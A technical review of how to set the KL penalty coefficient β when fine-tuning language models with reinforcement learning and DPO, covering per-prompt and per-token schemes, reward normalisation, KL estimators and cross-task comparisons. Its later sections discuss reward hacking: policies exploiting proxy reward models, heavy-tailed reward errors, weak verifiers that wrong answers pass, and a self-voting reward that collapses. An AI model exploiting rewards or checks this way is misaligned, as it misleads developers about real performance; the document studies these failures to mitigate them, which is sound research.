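Before training, the team sampled 30 responses to each prompt from the reference model to estimate the model's starting pass rate on that prompt. This took half an hour for the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run. The same samples can be reused for any choice of k or β.

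Thirty samples are enough for prompts of medium difficulty but too few for hard ones. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, the estimate of p* has a standard deviation of 0.026 for a prompt that starts at a 50% success rate and 0.123 for one that starts at 10%. For a prompt that starts at 1%, all thirty samples fail 74% of the time. The method then treats the prompt as impossible and sets the effective β to its minimum of 0.025, although the correct value is about 0.22. The hardest solvable prompts, which the method is supposed to help, therefore get the least reliable coefficients. On very easy prompts, the exact formula tends to infinity, so the DPO version caps β at 2.

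The experiments trained OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B checkpoints from before any reinforcement learning and tested them on AIME 2026 problems. Ordinary DPO helped most when the model had only a few tries per problem, but training with a separate β for each prompt and k = 2 did better as the number of tries grew. The team chose the constant β for ordinary DPO by searching over three values, which is fairer than using a default. If they chose it for success in one try, though, a larger constant might also have done better with many tries.

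Matrenok and colleagues tested the equivalence with A*PO, which needs only one new response per prompt. They multiplied the reward by the factor, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by it. They compared A*PO with PKPO, which optimises success in k tries directly and needs at least k new responses per prompt. On the hardest MATH problems, the two differed by no more than 0.5 percentage points when the number of tries at test time matched k. For k = 4, A*PO generated a quarter as many responses during training.

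The same results give less support to the idea that a larger k increases success over many tries. With 16 tries, the OLMo model solved 92.5% of problems when trained with k = 4 and 92.2% with k = 2. The Qwen model solved 88.3% with k = 4 and 89.4% with k = 2, and k = 2 was ahead at every number of tries measured. Both settings did far better than the untrained models, which solved 81.8% and 77.8%.

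The exact equivalence holds only for pass-or-fail rewards. With graded rewards, such as the share of tests that a program passes, the effective strength also depends on each response's reward, so no single β per prompt gives the same policy. In GRPO, scaling a pass-or-fail reward by prompt has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor. The developer has to apply the factor after that division or put it into β.

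### A different strength for each token

The KL divergence is summed over the tokens of a response, so training code can also give each token its own weight. Most such schemes choose the weight by entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many are plausible.

Archer, a method from Liu and colleagues, applies no KL penalty to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response and a coefficient of 0.001 to the other 80%. They argue that high-entropy tokens tend to mark decisions in the reasoning, where the policy should explore, while low-entropy tokens carry facts and word endings, which it should preserve. They set the threshold separately for each response because responses differ in overall entropy. With one threshold for the whole batch, as few as 4% of the tokens in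 a low-entropy response would count as high-entropy.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents SENT, a method that also exempts the uncertain tokens but uses three levels of strength.

| | Archer | SENT |
|---|---|---|
| β on high-entropy tokens | 0 | 0 |
| β on other tokens | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| β on the most influential of these | 0.001 | 2 |
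| What else changes | wider limits on updates to high-entropy tokens | easier problems first |

SENT uses covariance to find the most influential tokens. For each token, it multiplies how far the log-probability is above average by how far the advantage (the reward relative to the group) is above average. The product is large when the policy is confident in the token and the response earned a high reward. Updates on these tokens reduce entropy the most.

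The two papers justify nearly the same rule in different ways. Liu and colleagues want to protect knowledge, while Cao and colleagues want to stop the policy from becoming certain too early. A small calculation supports the second explanation better. If the reference model gives a token 99% probability and the policy gives it 99.9%, the divergence is about 0.007 nats, so a penalty there hardly matters. If the reference model was split evenly between two tokens and the policy now gives one of them 99.9%, the divergence is about 0.69 nats, a hundred times as much. The policy is confident in both cases, so both count as low-entropy tokens. The penalty therefore acts mainly where the policy has become much more certain than the reference model was. Archer's main results use only mathematics and programming benchmarks, so they don't directly test whether it preserves facts.

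In theory, unlike training with a β for each prompt, the rule also leaves training with no fixed ideal policy to approach, because the weights depend on the policy's current state. When a token has no penalty, the ideal policy at that position always picks the token that leads to the highest expected value, so entropy there falls. The token may then drop below the threshold, which brings the penalty back.

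### What the token-level ablations show

Archer raised the average score of Qwen3-4B on six mathematics benchmarks to 67.1, from 61.6 with GRPO. The GRPO run had no KL term and used narrower limits on updates, so the gain reflects both differences. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model discussed in the case for removing the penalty, the update limits mattered about as much as the KL weights. Widening the limit on uncertain tokens from 0.2 to 0.5 raised the score on LiveCodeBench from 27.7 to 29.4, but widening it to 0.6 lowered the score to 26.0. The entropy threshold also affected results. Exempting 10% of tokens instead of 20% lowered the mathematics average by 1.3 points, and exempting 30% lowered it by 0.2. A developer who adopts Archer has to choose two KL weights, two update limits and a threshold, and a poor choice of any one can cancel much of the gain.

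Cao and colleagues separate the parts of their method more fully. The table shows average results across their six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 35.4 |
| GRPO, easier problems first | 42.1 |
| GRPO, β = 0.5 on low-entropy tokens | 42.3 |
| GRPO, both levels of β | 43.3 |
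| All of SENT | 43.8 |

The token-level penalty gains 7.9 points over GRPO. Ordering the problems by difficulty gains 6.7 points without the penalty, and using both gains only half a point more than the penalty alone. But the GRPO baseline ended up worse than the untrained model, and almost anything that stabilises training will look effective against a baseline that has failed that badly. Two unrelated remedies can then each seem to explain most of the improvement.

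Both papers also compare the penalty with masking, which removes low-entropy (predictable) tokens from the update. Keeping those tokens and penalising them scored about one point higher than masking them (67.1 against 66.0 for Archer, and 44.0 against 43.0 for SENT over a larger set of measurements). This supports learning from predictable tokens under a penalty, but it doesn't show that uncertain tokens should go unpenalised.

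Showing that it helps to vary the strength by token requires a comparison with the same coefficient on every token. Liu and colleagues write that a uniform penalty slows learning and lowers the final score, but their table of KL weights varies only the weight on low-entropy tokens. SENT's ablation doesn't include a uniform coefficient either. SENT's coefficients are also 500 to 2,000 times Archer's, so the two papers give no common starting point for choosing a coefficient.

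ARES relaxes its KL budget to give the model room for longer reasoning, which avoids fixed coefficients but still requires choosing a target. DRPO is the only token-level scheme here compared directly with a plain KL penalty, but it measures drift from the sampler, so its success is weak evidence about how tightly to hold each token to the reference model.

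## Does the same coefficient mean the same thing in two tasks?

β is a price, in reward per nat of KL divergence, so its meaning depends on how the training code scales the reward and how it measures the divergence. If one task does best with β = 0.001 and another with 0.01, the tasks may really need anchors of different strength. Or the code may be applying the same anchor in different units. In reinforcement learning, the units can differ through reward normalisation, response length and the KL estimator. In DPO, β also has a second job, which makes its values hard to compare with the others.

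### Dividing the reward by its standard deviation

GRPO usually divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation σ, so on a single prompt it maximises

E[r]/σ − β · KL

Multiplying everything by σ doesn't change which policy is best, and gives

E[r] − βσ · KL

The effective coefficient relative to the raw reward is therefore βσ. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.14 at 2%. The same β therefore anchors a prompt with a 2% pass rate about 3.6 times more weakly than one with a 50% pass rate. The anchor is equally weak at a 98% pass rate, where σ is also 0.14.

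That ratio holds only at the start of training. In Mroueh's analysis, σ comes from the latest policy, so the effective coefficient changes with the pass rate. In each round, the ideal policy's odds of passing are the reference model's odds times exp(1/(βσ)). With β = 1, a prompt that starts at a 50% pass rate has an effective coefficient of 0.5 and a first target of 88%. At 88%, σ is 0.32, so the next target is 96%, and the pass rate keeps climbing towards 100% as the anchor weakens. On a prompt that starts at 2%, σ grows as the policy improves, and the pass rate settles near 20%. The effective coefficient there is 0.4, so this prompt ends with the stronger anchor of the two, although it started with the weaker one.

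Small groups also narrow the gap, because the code estimates σ from the sampled responses. In a group of 8, the smallest nonzero estimate is 0.33, when one response passes or one fails. Averaged over many groups, the anchor on the 2% prompt is only about 1.4 times weaker than on the 50% prompt with groups of 8, and about 2.4 times weaker with groups of 32. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when a single response passes, not dividing by σ shrinks the advantage nearly threefold in a group of 8, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

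With graded rewards, the division can magnify trivial differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The two groups have similar advantages after the division, so the effective β is ten times smaller in the second group, where the rewards barely differ. In the paper's test, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. The final recipe multiplies every advantage by 6 instead, which would make any KL penalty six times weaker relative to the reward. *Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques in reinforcement learning for reasoning, also found training more stable without the division when rewards were highly concentrated.

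There is a case for dividing rewards by their standard deviation if the aim is to move the policy about equally far on every prompt. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large β, the distance from the starting policy to the ideal one is about 1/(2β²) with standardised rewards, whatever the pass rate p. With raw rewards, the distance is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at a pass rate of 50%. Standardising therefore makes the same β give roughly the same distance on every prompt, much like the even split in the earlier example with two tasks. The approximation fails at the very small values of β now common, because the ideal policy then passes almost every time with or without standardising.

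Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* computes one σ per group by default and can instead compute one over the whole batch. With a batch-wide σ, all prompts in a batch have the same effective β, but adding a task with widely spread rewards raises σ and tightens the anchor on every other task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these statistics are noisy on small minibatches. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not divide by σ, so the pass rate has no effect on its effective β.

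The order of operations also matters. If the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before standardising, it divides both by the same number, so their ratio stays at β. But when every response in a group fails, only the penalty varies, and standardising gives it a standard deviation of 1 whether β was 0.001 or 1. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) derives the same cancellation for the coefficient of a length penalty, and avoids it by normalising the reward and the penalty separately before weighting them.

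### Long and short responses

The KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a drift of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.2 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 20,000. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.01 on the short response and 1 on the long one, enough to cancel the whole reward for a correct answer.

If the code subtracts the average per token instead of the sum, both responses get the same penalty, 0.00005. The penalty per nat of the whole response is then β divided by the response's length, so it is 100 times smaller for the long response. A developer who tuned β on short answers under one convention can infer almost nothing from it about long reasoning under the other.

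The original GRPO formula also averages over tokens, but this shrinks the reward term and the KL term by the same factor. The penalty per nat is therefore still β relative to the reward, although each token of a long response counts for less in the update. Hugging Face's documentation describes two alternatives, dividing by the number of tokens in the batch or by a constant. These also scale both terms equally, so they change the weight of long responses against short ones but not the penalty for drift relative to the reward within a response.

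Length also matters when the KL term is in the loss. Suppose an early token commits the model to 20,000 tokens of unusual reasoning, which add 20 nats of divergence. If the penalty is part of the reward, those 20 nats count against the early token, but if it is in the loss, only the token's own divergence counts. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the usual loss gives only part of the KL gradient because it leaves out this later divergence. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss, as GRPO does, therefore weakens the anchor most on tasks with long responses. This fits DeepSeek's reason for the move, that a penalty in the reward may discourage long responses.

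A penalty in the loss can still limit response length, because it resists the small token-level changes that make responses longer. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained translation models using GRPO. Without the penalty, responses became shorter at first and then trended longer. Most of the gain in translation quality came in roughly the first 400 steps, before responses grew much, so the extra length did little for quality.

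The summed penalty is also spread unevenly within a response. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides reasoning into steps of 100 to 500 tokens and one-token decisions about whether to stop or try again. Because the penalty adds up over tokens, it is about a hundred times larger for a step than for a decision. The same β can therefore constrain the steps far more than the decisions, and the balance depends on how many decisions a task involves.

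### How the code estimates the divergence

Most training code uses one of two estimators, k1 and k3. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

k1 = −log ρ

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens 50% each and the policy gives them 80% and 20%.

| Sampled token | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|
| The one at 80% | 0.470 | 0.095 |
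| The one at 20% | −0.916 | 0.584 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 0.193 | 0.193 |

Both estimators equal the true divergence on average. k3 is never negative and usually varies less, so many developers prefer it. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and that gradient can be wrong even when the estimator is correct on average.

The code treats the KL estimate as a fixed adjustment to the sampled token's reward when the estimate is part of the reward, but differentiates it when it is part of the loss. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce each option to a single coefficient that shows how strongly the penalty pushes a sampled token's probability down (if positive) or up (if negative).

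| Policy's probability ÷ reference model's | k1 in the reward | k1 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 1 | −99 |

Only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the penalty weights every token's gradient by 1 and its effect averages out to zero, so β adds noise without anchoring the policy. k3 in the loss is a good approximation close to the reference model. Further away, it is too weak on tokens that have become more likely and far too strong on tokens that have become rare. Its error therefore depends on how far a task moves the policy, so the same β can give an accurate gradient on one task and a very inaccurate one on another.

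Tang and Munos show that putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two models. Maximizing reward with this penalty leads to a different ideal policy, π_ref · β/(λ − r), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The next table applies both formulas to pass-or-fail rewards with β = 0.5, treating each response as a single choice.

| Starting pass rate | Intended divergence | Swapped divergence |
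|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 51% |
| 10% | 45% | 59% |
| 50% | 88% | 81% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 97% |

The swapped version allows much more change on hard prompts and slightly less on easy ones. A developer who switched estimators could easily mistake this for a change in what hard tasks need. Real training follows this pattern less exactly, because the code applies k3 token by token to the policy's own samples, and the resulting penalty doesn't exactly match any divergence between whole responses.

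*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the estimator by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. This ratio starts at 1, but differentiating it adds k3 to the coefficient, which becomes (ρ − 1 − log ρ) + (1 − ρ) = −log ρ, the same as for k1 in the reward. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the uncorrected version puts unbounded weight on tokens that the policy has made much rarer, and the resulting noise can destabilise training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gets the same coefficient by combining the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, which is (log ρ)²/2. Neither fix includes a token's effect on later tokens.

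### What the choice of estimator does in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They put k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Configuration | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | unstable at some values of β |
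| k3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | biased | stable |

They then compared the two stable configurations on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. k1 in the reward did better throughout. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions. For the Llama model, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. The correct gradient therefore doesn't consistently help more outside the training domain.

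Shah and colleagues compared configurations at the same β rather than at the same distance from the reference model. Higher values of β lowered performance, so a configuration that restrained the policy less at the same β would look better for that reason alone. They found that KL(π_ref ‖ π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, but k3 in the loss minimises a quantity close to this one. They conclude that their measurements don't explain the difference in performance.

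Tang and Munos instead plotted training reward against the KL divergence of whole responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same kind of mathematics problems at β = 0.001, and the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar curves. Both policies stayed close to the reference model, where the two penalties nearly agree. They also used the KL term alone to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The two models start far apart, and k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradient worked. So the choice of estimator matters most in long training runs that move the policy a long way.

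Shah and colleagues also found that the best penalty strength, β, can change with the training system even when the task stays the same. When the Qwen model learned from its own fresh responses, a smaller β gave better results. When the sampler's weights lagged far behind those of the model being trained, training without a penalty became unstable, and β = 0.005 stabilised it. Someone who compared a synchronous run on mathematics with an asynchronous run on tool use could therefore mistake an effect of the lag for a difference between the tasks.

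Some comparisons between algorithms have the same problem. *AutoRule* (2025) uses k1 for PPO and k3 for GRPO, following the implementation in OpenRLHF, so the same β would not produce the same anchor in both.

### β in DPO

DPO has no numerical reward whose scale a developer can set. At its ideal policy, β · d equals the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other, where d is again the difference between the two responses' log-ratios.

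The same coefficient implies a different separation, d, in different tasks, and in DPO the separation depends on how strongly people agree. If 95% of people prefer the better response, the log-odds are 2.9, and DPO with β = 0.1 gives a d of 29. If only 60% prefer it, d is 4. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and the same β, d is 10.

Most data sets, however, record only one choice per pair, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as d grows and has no minimum. β then mainly sets the value of d at which the loss levels off, which is ten times larger when β is ten times smaller. How far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

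A large d doesn't imply a large KL divergence. The policy can reach d = 29 by making an already rare response far rarer, which hardly changes the divergence because the policy almost never generated that response. The gains from β-DPO and ε-DPO are therefore weak evidence about the best β for any task in reinforcement learning.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose two tasks need the same anchor, a penalty of 0.001 points of raw reward per nat of divergence from the reference model, summed over the whole response. The first task has a 50% pass rate and 200-token responses, and the second has a 2% pass rate and 20,000-token responses. The β that produces this anchor at the start of training depends on the code's conventions.

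| Reward | KL penalty subtracted from it | β for the first task | β for the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw | sum over tokens | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| standardised | sum over tokens | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| raw | average per token | 0.2 | 20 |
| standardised | average per token | 0.4 | 143 |

A sweep could thus report best values of β that differ 3.6-fold, 100-fold or more than 350-fold between tasks that need the same anchor. To rule this out, a comparison has to:

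1. express rewards in the same units of value, and report their standard deviation on each task;
2. add up the divergence in the same way, and report the total per response as well as the average per token;
3. use the same estimator in the same place, preferably one with the correct gradient;
4. keep the reference model, the sampler's lag, the learning rate and the limits on updates the same;
5. sweep β separately for each training task, not just for each benchmark.

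The results should show the true quality of the responses against both β and the measured KL divergence. If quality peaks at the same divergence in both tasks but at different values of β, the tasks differ only in the β needed to reach that divergence. Whether that difference in β is real depends on the units in which each task measures reward and divergence.

Sweeps on a single training task come closest to meeting these conditions. Shah and colleagues kept most settings fixed while varying β, and Tang and Munos reported the distance, but both groups did their main tests on mathematics. Sweeps that score one trained model on several benchmarks, like Park and colleagues' in *TAROT*, hold the units fixed but don't vary the training task. In *LLMZERO*, Fang and colleagues trained separately on four tasks, but their agent changed the learning rate whenever it changed the KL coefficient. Lists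 of coefficients from different papers meet almost none of the conditions.

The domains in *DeepSeek-V3.2* all used the same formula, so normalisation and the choice of estimator can't explain why they benefited from different anchor strengths. Response length and reward scale remain possible explanations, but the report doesn't give either by domain.

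## Does the risk of reward exploitation differ enough between tasks to matter?

Even with β in the same units everywhere, two tasks can need anchors of different strength if the policy can exploit the reward more easily in one of them. The evidence suggests this risk differs enough between tasks to matter. It depends more on what produces the reward than on the subject of the task, and in some of the worst cases no sensible β removes it.

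### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of reward exploitation. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next they trained a policy on a small model's score (the proxy reward) while tracking the large model's score (the true reward). As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose to a peak and then fell.

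Random error in the proxy explains part of this. A policy that favours high-scoring responses favours both good responses and those the proxy overrates by chance. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score reflects only half a point of quality on average. That slows the rise in true reward but can't reverse it. In the earlier formula β_i = β · a · c / t, this effect corresponds to a constant t of 0.5, so doubling β corrects for it.

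The fall needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy keeps adding text long after doing so has stopped helping. The share t then shrinks as the policy drifts and can turn negative, so no fixed correction is right for the whole run.

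Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this loss of reliability directly. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, using a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They periodically checked how often the proxy and a stronger reward model agreed on which of two responses was better. Agreement fell towards 50%, the level expected by chance, as the policy moved away from the reference model.

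### How far the best distance moves

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the true reward with

R = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant a describes the gain from optimisation and b how quickly exploitation erodes it. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β is unrelated to the anchor.) The peak is where the slope, a − b · log d − b, equals zero, which gives a KL divergence of exp(2(a/b − 1)). The values of a and b in this table are invented.

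| | a = 1, b = 0.5 | a = 1, b = 0.4 | a = 1, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 7.4 | 20 | 403 |
| True reward at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 | 5.02 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone (nats) | 55 | 148 | 2,981 |

Lowering b by a fifth nearly triples the best distance. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The best distance therefore seems to depend much more on the reward model than on the policy, which favours setting the anchor's strength according to the source of the reward.

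A developer can still ignore modest differences in reward quality between domains, but not large ones. The curve is flat near its peak, so even a big change in the best distance may lose little reward. Suppose b is 0.5 in one domain and 0.4 in another, and the developer holds both at 11.5 nats. Together they lose only 3% of the reward they would get at their separate peaks. If b is 0.25 in the second domain instead, the best common distance is 28 nats and the loss is 38%.

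The matching values of β differ less than the distances do. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. If it grows by 1 point per unit of d, the policy settles where d = 1/(2β), so it reaches the three peaks when β is about 0.18, 0.11 and 0.025. Under the same assumption, because the policy responds only to the proxy, a common β takes all the domains to the same distance, however unreliable their rewards are.

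All of this assumes that b differs between real domains, which Gao and colleagues did not measure. They trained on a broad mixture of instructions and did not fit separate curves for each task, though results seemed similar in a second environment, where a model answers questions using the web. Ono and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions. The model's win rate against reference responses rose from 27% to 67% on summaries but fell from 38% to 27% on instructions. They had picked the best of six values of β between 0 and 0.2, so tuning β within that range did not prevent the decline on instructions. However, they used 116,000 training prompts for summaries and only 10,000 for instructions, so the kind of task alone may not explain the contrast.

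### Penalising and stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, it raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the initial policy but left the true reward unchanged. It also made training settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings, and PPO already limits the size of each update. The finding also can't be universal, since the experiments with reference resets described at the start reached similar proxy scores with clearly different true rewards.

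If the penalty only has the effect of stopping training early, a developer with a single task can stop early without it. In a mixed run, all domains share the same weights and must stop at the same step. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If reward in a domain with b = 0.5 peaks at step 1,000, reward in a domain with b = 0.4 that drifts at the same pace peaks at about step 1,650. Stopping at the first peak leaves the second domain 9% below its best reward, while stopping at the second peak leaves the first domain 18% below its best.

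If the developer dropped the first domain's prompts at step 1,000, training on the other domain would still change the shared weights, and no term in the objective would limit the effect on the first domain. A separate β for the first domain can slow its drift while the rest of the run continues. The finding about early stopping therefore weakens the general case for a penalty, but not the case for using one in this way. Training a specialist for each domain avoids the problem, because each specialist can stop at its own peak.

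Another way to move the peak is to collect fresh judgements and retrain the reward model during the run. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance over k rounds adds b · d · log k to the true reward, if a and b stay the same and the distances d add up. By that estimate, two rounds would move the first peak in the table from 7.4 to about 30 nats. Ono and colleagues raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 21% to 58% by retraining the reward model every 100,000 samples. The 58% result comes from one seed, but the gain is much larger than most gains from tuning β.

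### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its performance shows the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on preferences between Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of β with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak anchor often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data.

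The curve from reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in d fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the results don't establish the exact shape. That matters for anyone using the formula to predict a peak they haven't reached.

Model size had a much larger effect than in reinforcement learning. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This is probably because a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a smaller policy is a worse reward model. A β chosen for a task on one model may therefore fail on another model.

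DPO also allows a kind of drift that β cannot prevent, because its loss compares only responses that appear in the data. Suppose one person prefers response A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest when the policy keeps A and B equally likely relative to the reference model. At every β, the policy can reach this minimum by giving A and B half the probability each, or by giving nearly all of it to a third response that nobody judged.

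### What more preference data allows

The quality of a reward model depends on how much data it learned from as well as on its size. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and that more data improved the true reward, but they found no clean law for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

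σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The argument starts from the fact that the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A budget of K nats lets the policy choose among roughly exp(K) candidates, but M comparisons provide information about only a limited number of them. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because too large a budget increases the risk of reward exploitation and too small a budget leaves some of the data's information unused. With p at 1%, 30,000 comparisons support a budget of about 5.7 nats, and 300,000 support about 8.0.

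The difference between tasks looks more manageable under this law than under the earlier curve. If one domain's reward model learned from a hundred times as many comparisons as another's, its budget should be only 4.6 nats larger. That would still more than double a small budget, but it would not require a hundredfold difference in β. A developer can also count the comparisons before training starts, whereas a and b can be measured only after a run has gone too far.

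Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Because log M explained 99.0%, the square root is less certain than the logarithm, although tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root.

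These fits describe the height of the peak, not the distance at which it occurs. The experiments also trained no policies. They either picked the best of up to 8,192 responses from the reference model, which corresponds to a distance of at most about 8 nats, or reweighted those responses. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the reference model for the same gain. In the summarising runs by Ono and colleagues, the true reward peaked at around 100 nats. A developer can therefore use the logarithm from this law, but not its budgets.

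### Errors too extreme for any β

For some reward errors, those with heavy tails, a KL penalty gives no protection at any strength. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where they treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows.

Suppose the proxy reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference model. A policy that produces an error of 10,000 in one response out of a thousand raises its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.01 nats. An error of a million in one response out of 100,000 gives the same gain for about 0.00015 nats. With even larger and rarer errors, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero and the responses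 get no better. If the probability were exp(−t) instead, the first policy's KL divergence would be about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, lowering β raises the true reward without limit. The errors don't seem to be independent of quality in practice, so this guarantee is weak. Their result for heavy-tailed errors is also limited, because it shows that bad policies with high scores exist but not that training finds them. They think a KL budget would be riskier than a fixed β, since once the policy can't move further from the reference model, training may reduce quality to make rare exploits more extreme.

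They also examined two open reward models. Scores on ordinary responses looked light-tailed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence from the reference model by about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. Heavy tails could therefore be a danger with future rewards, but they are not an observed difference between today's tasks.

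Clipping the scores is also a simpler remedy than tuning β. It gives the reward fixed upper and lower limits, so its errors can't be unlimited, and a developer can apply it in any domain where the scores seem prone to outliers. GRPO already has a partial safeguard because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which in a group of 8 limits any response's advantage to about 2.6, however extreme its score.

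### Verifiers are bounded but not safe

A pass-or-fail check has no extreme scores, but a wrong response can still pass it, as with the weak Tmax verifiers and the word-limit check in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Knowing that a task is verifiable is therefore not enough to decide whether β can be zero.

β has a different effect when the reward comes from a weak check than when it comes from a reward model. With a weak check, the ideal policy keeps the responses that pass in their original proportions, so changing β doesn't change the ratio of real solutions to exploits. Here are the percentages of real solutions and exploits for two invented prompts.

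| | Reference model | β = 0.5 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: real solutions | 10% | 43% | 91% |
| Prompt 1: exploits | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Prompt 2: real solutions | 0.1% | 0.7% | 9% |
| Prompt 2: exploits | 1% | 7% | 91% |

If an exploit is no worse than an honest failure, a smaller β is better on both prompts. If an exploit does as much harm as a real solution does good, a smaller β still helps on the first prompt, but any training makes results on the second worse. A moderate β is not the best choice for a single prompt in either case. The developer should train on the first prompt with a light anchor and repair or remove the second. The risk is highest where exploits are easier for the reference model than real solutions, which is likely on hard tasks with hastily written checks.

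Results in real training can be worse than this. When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer favours the original ratio, so the policy can settle on whichever passing response is easiest to learn. Shared weights can also spread an exploit from one prompt to others. A tiny β preserves the ratio in theory, but in practice it may barely restrain the policy.

Some developers replace known answers with a vote among the model's own responses, which makes the reward much easier to exploit. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each and rewarding those that gave the most common answer. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and the model ended up giving the same final answer to different problems. Training on the same problems with known answers stayed stable. Both runs used mathematics problems,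 so setting β by subject would have given them the same value.

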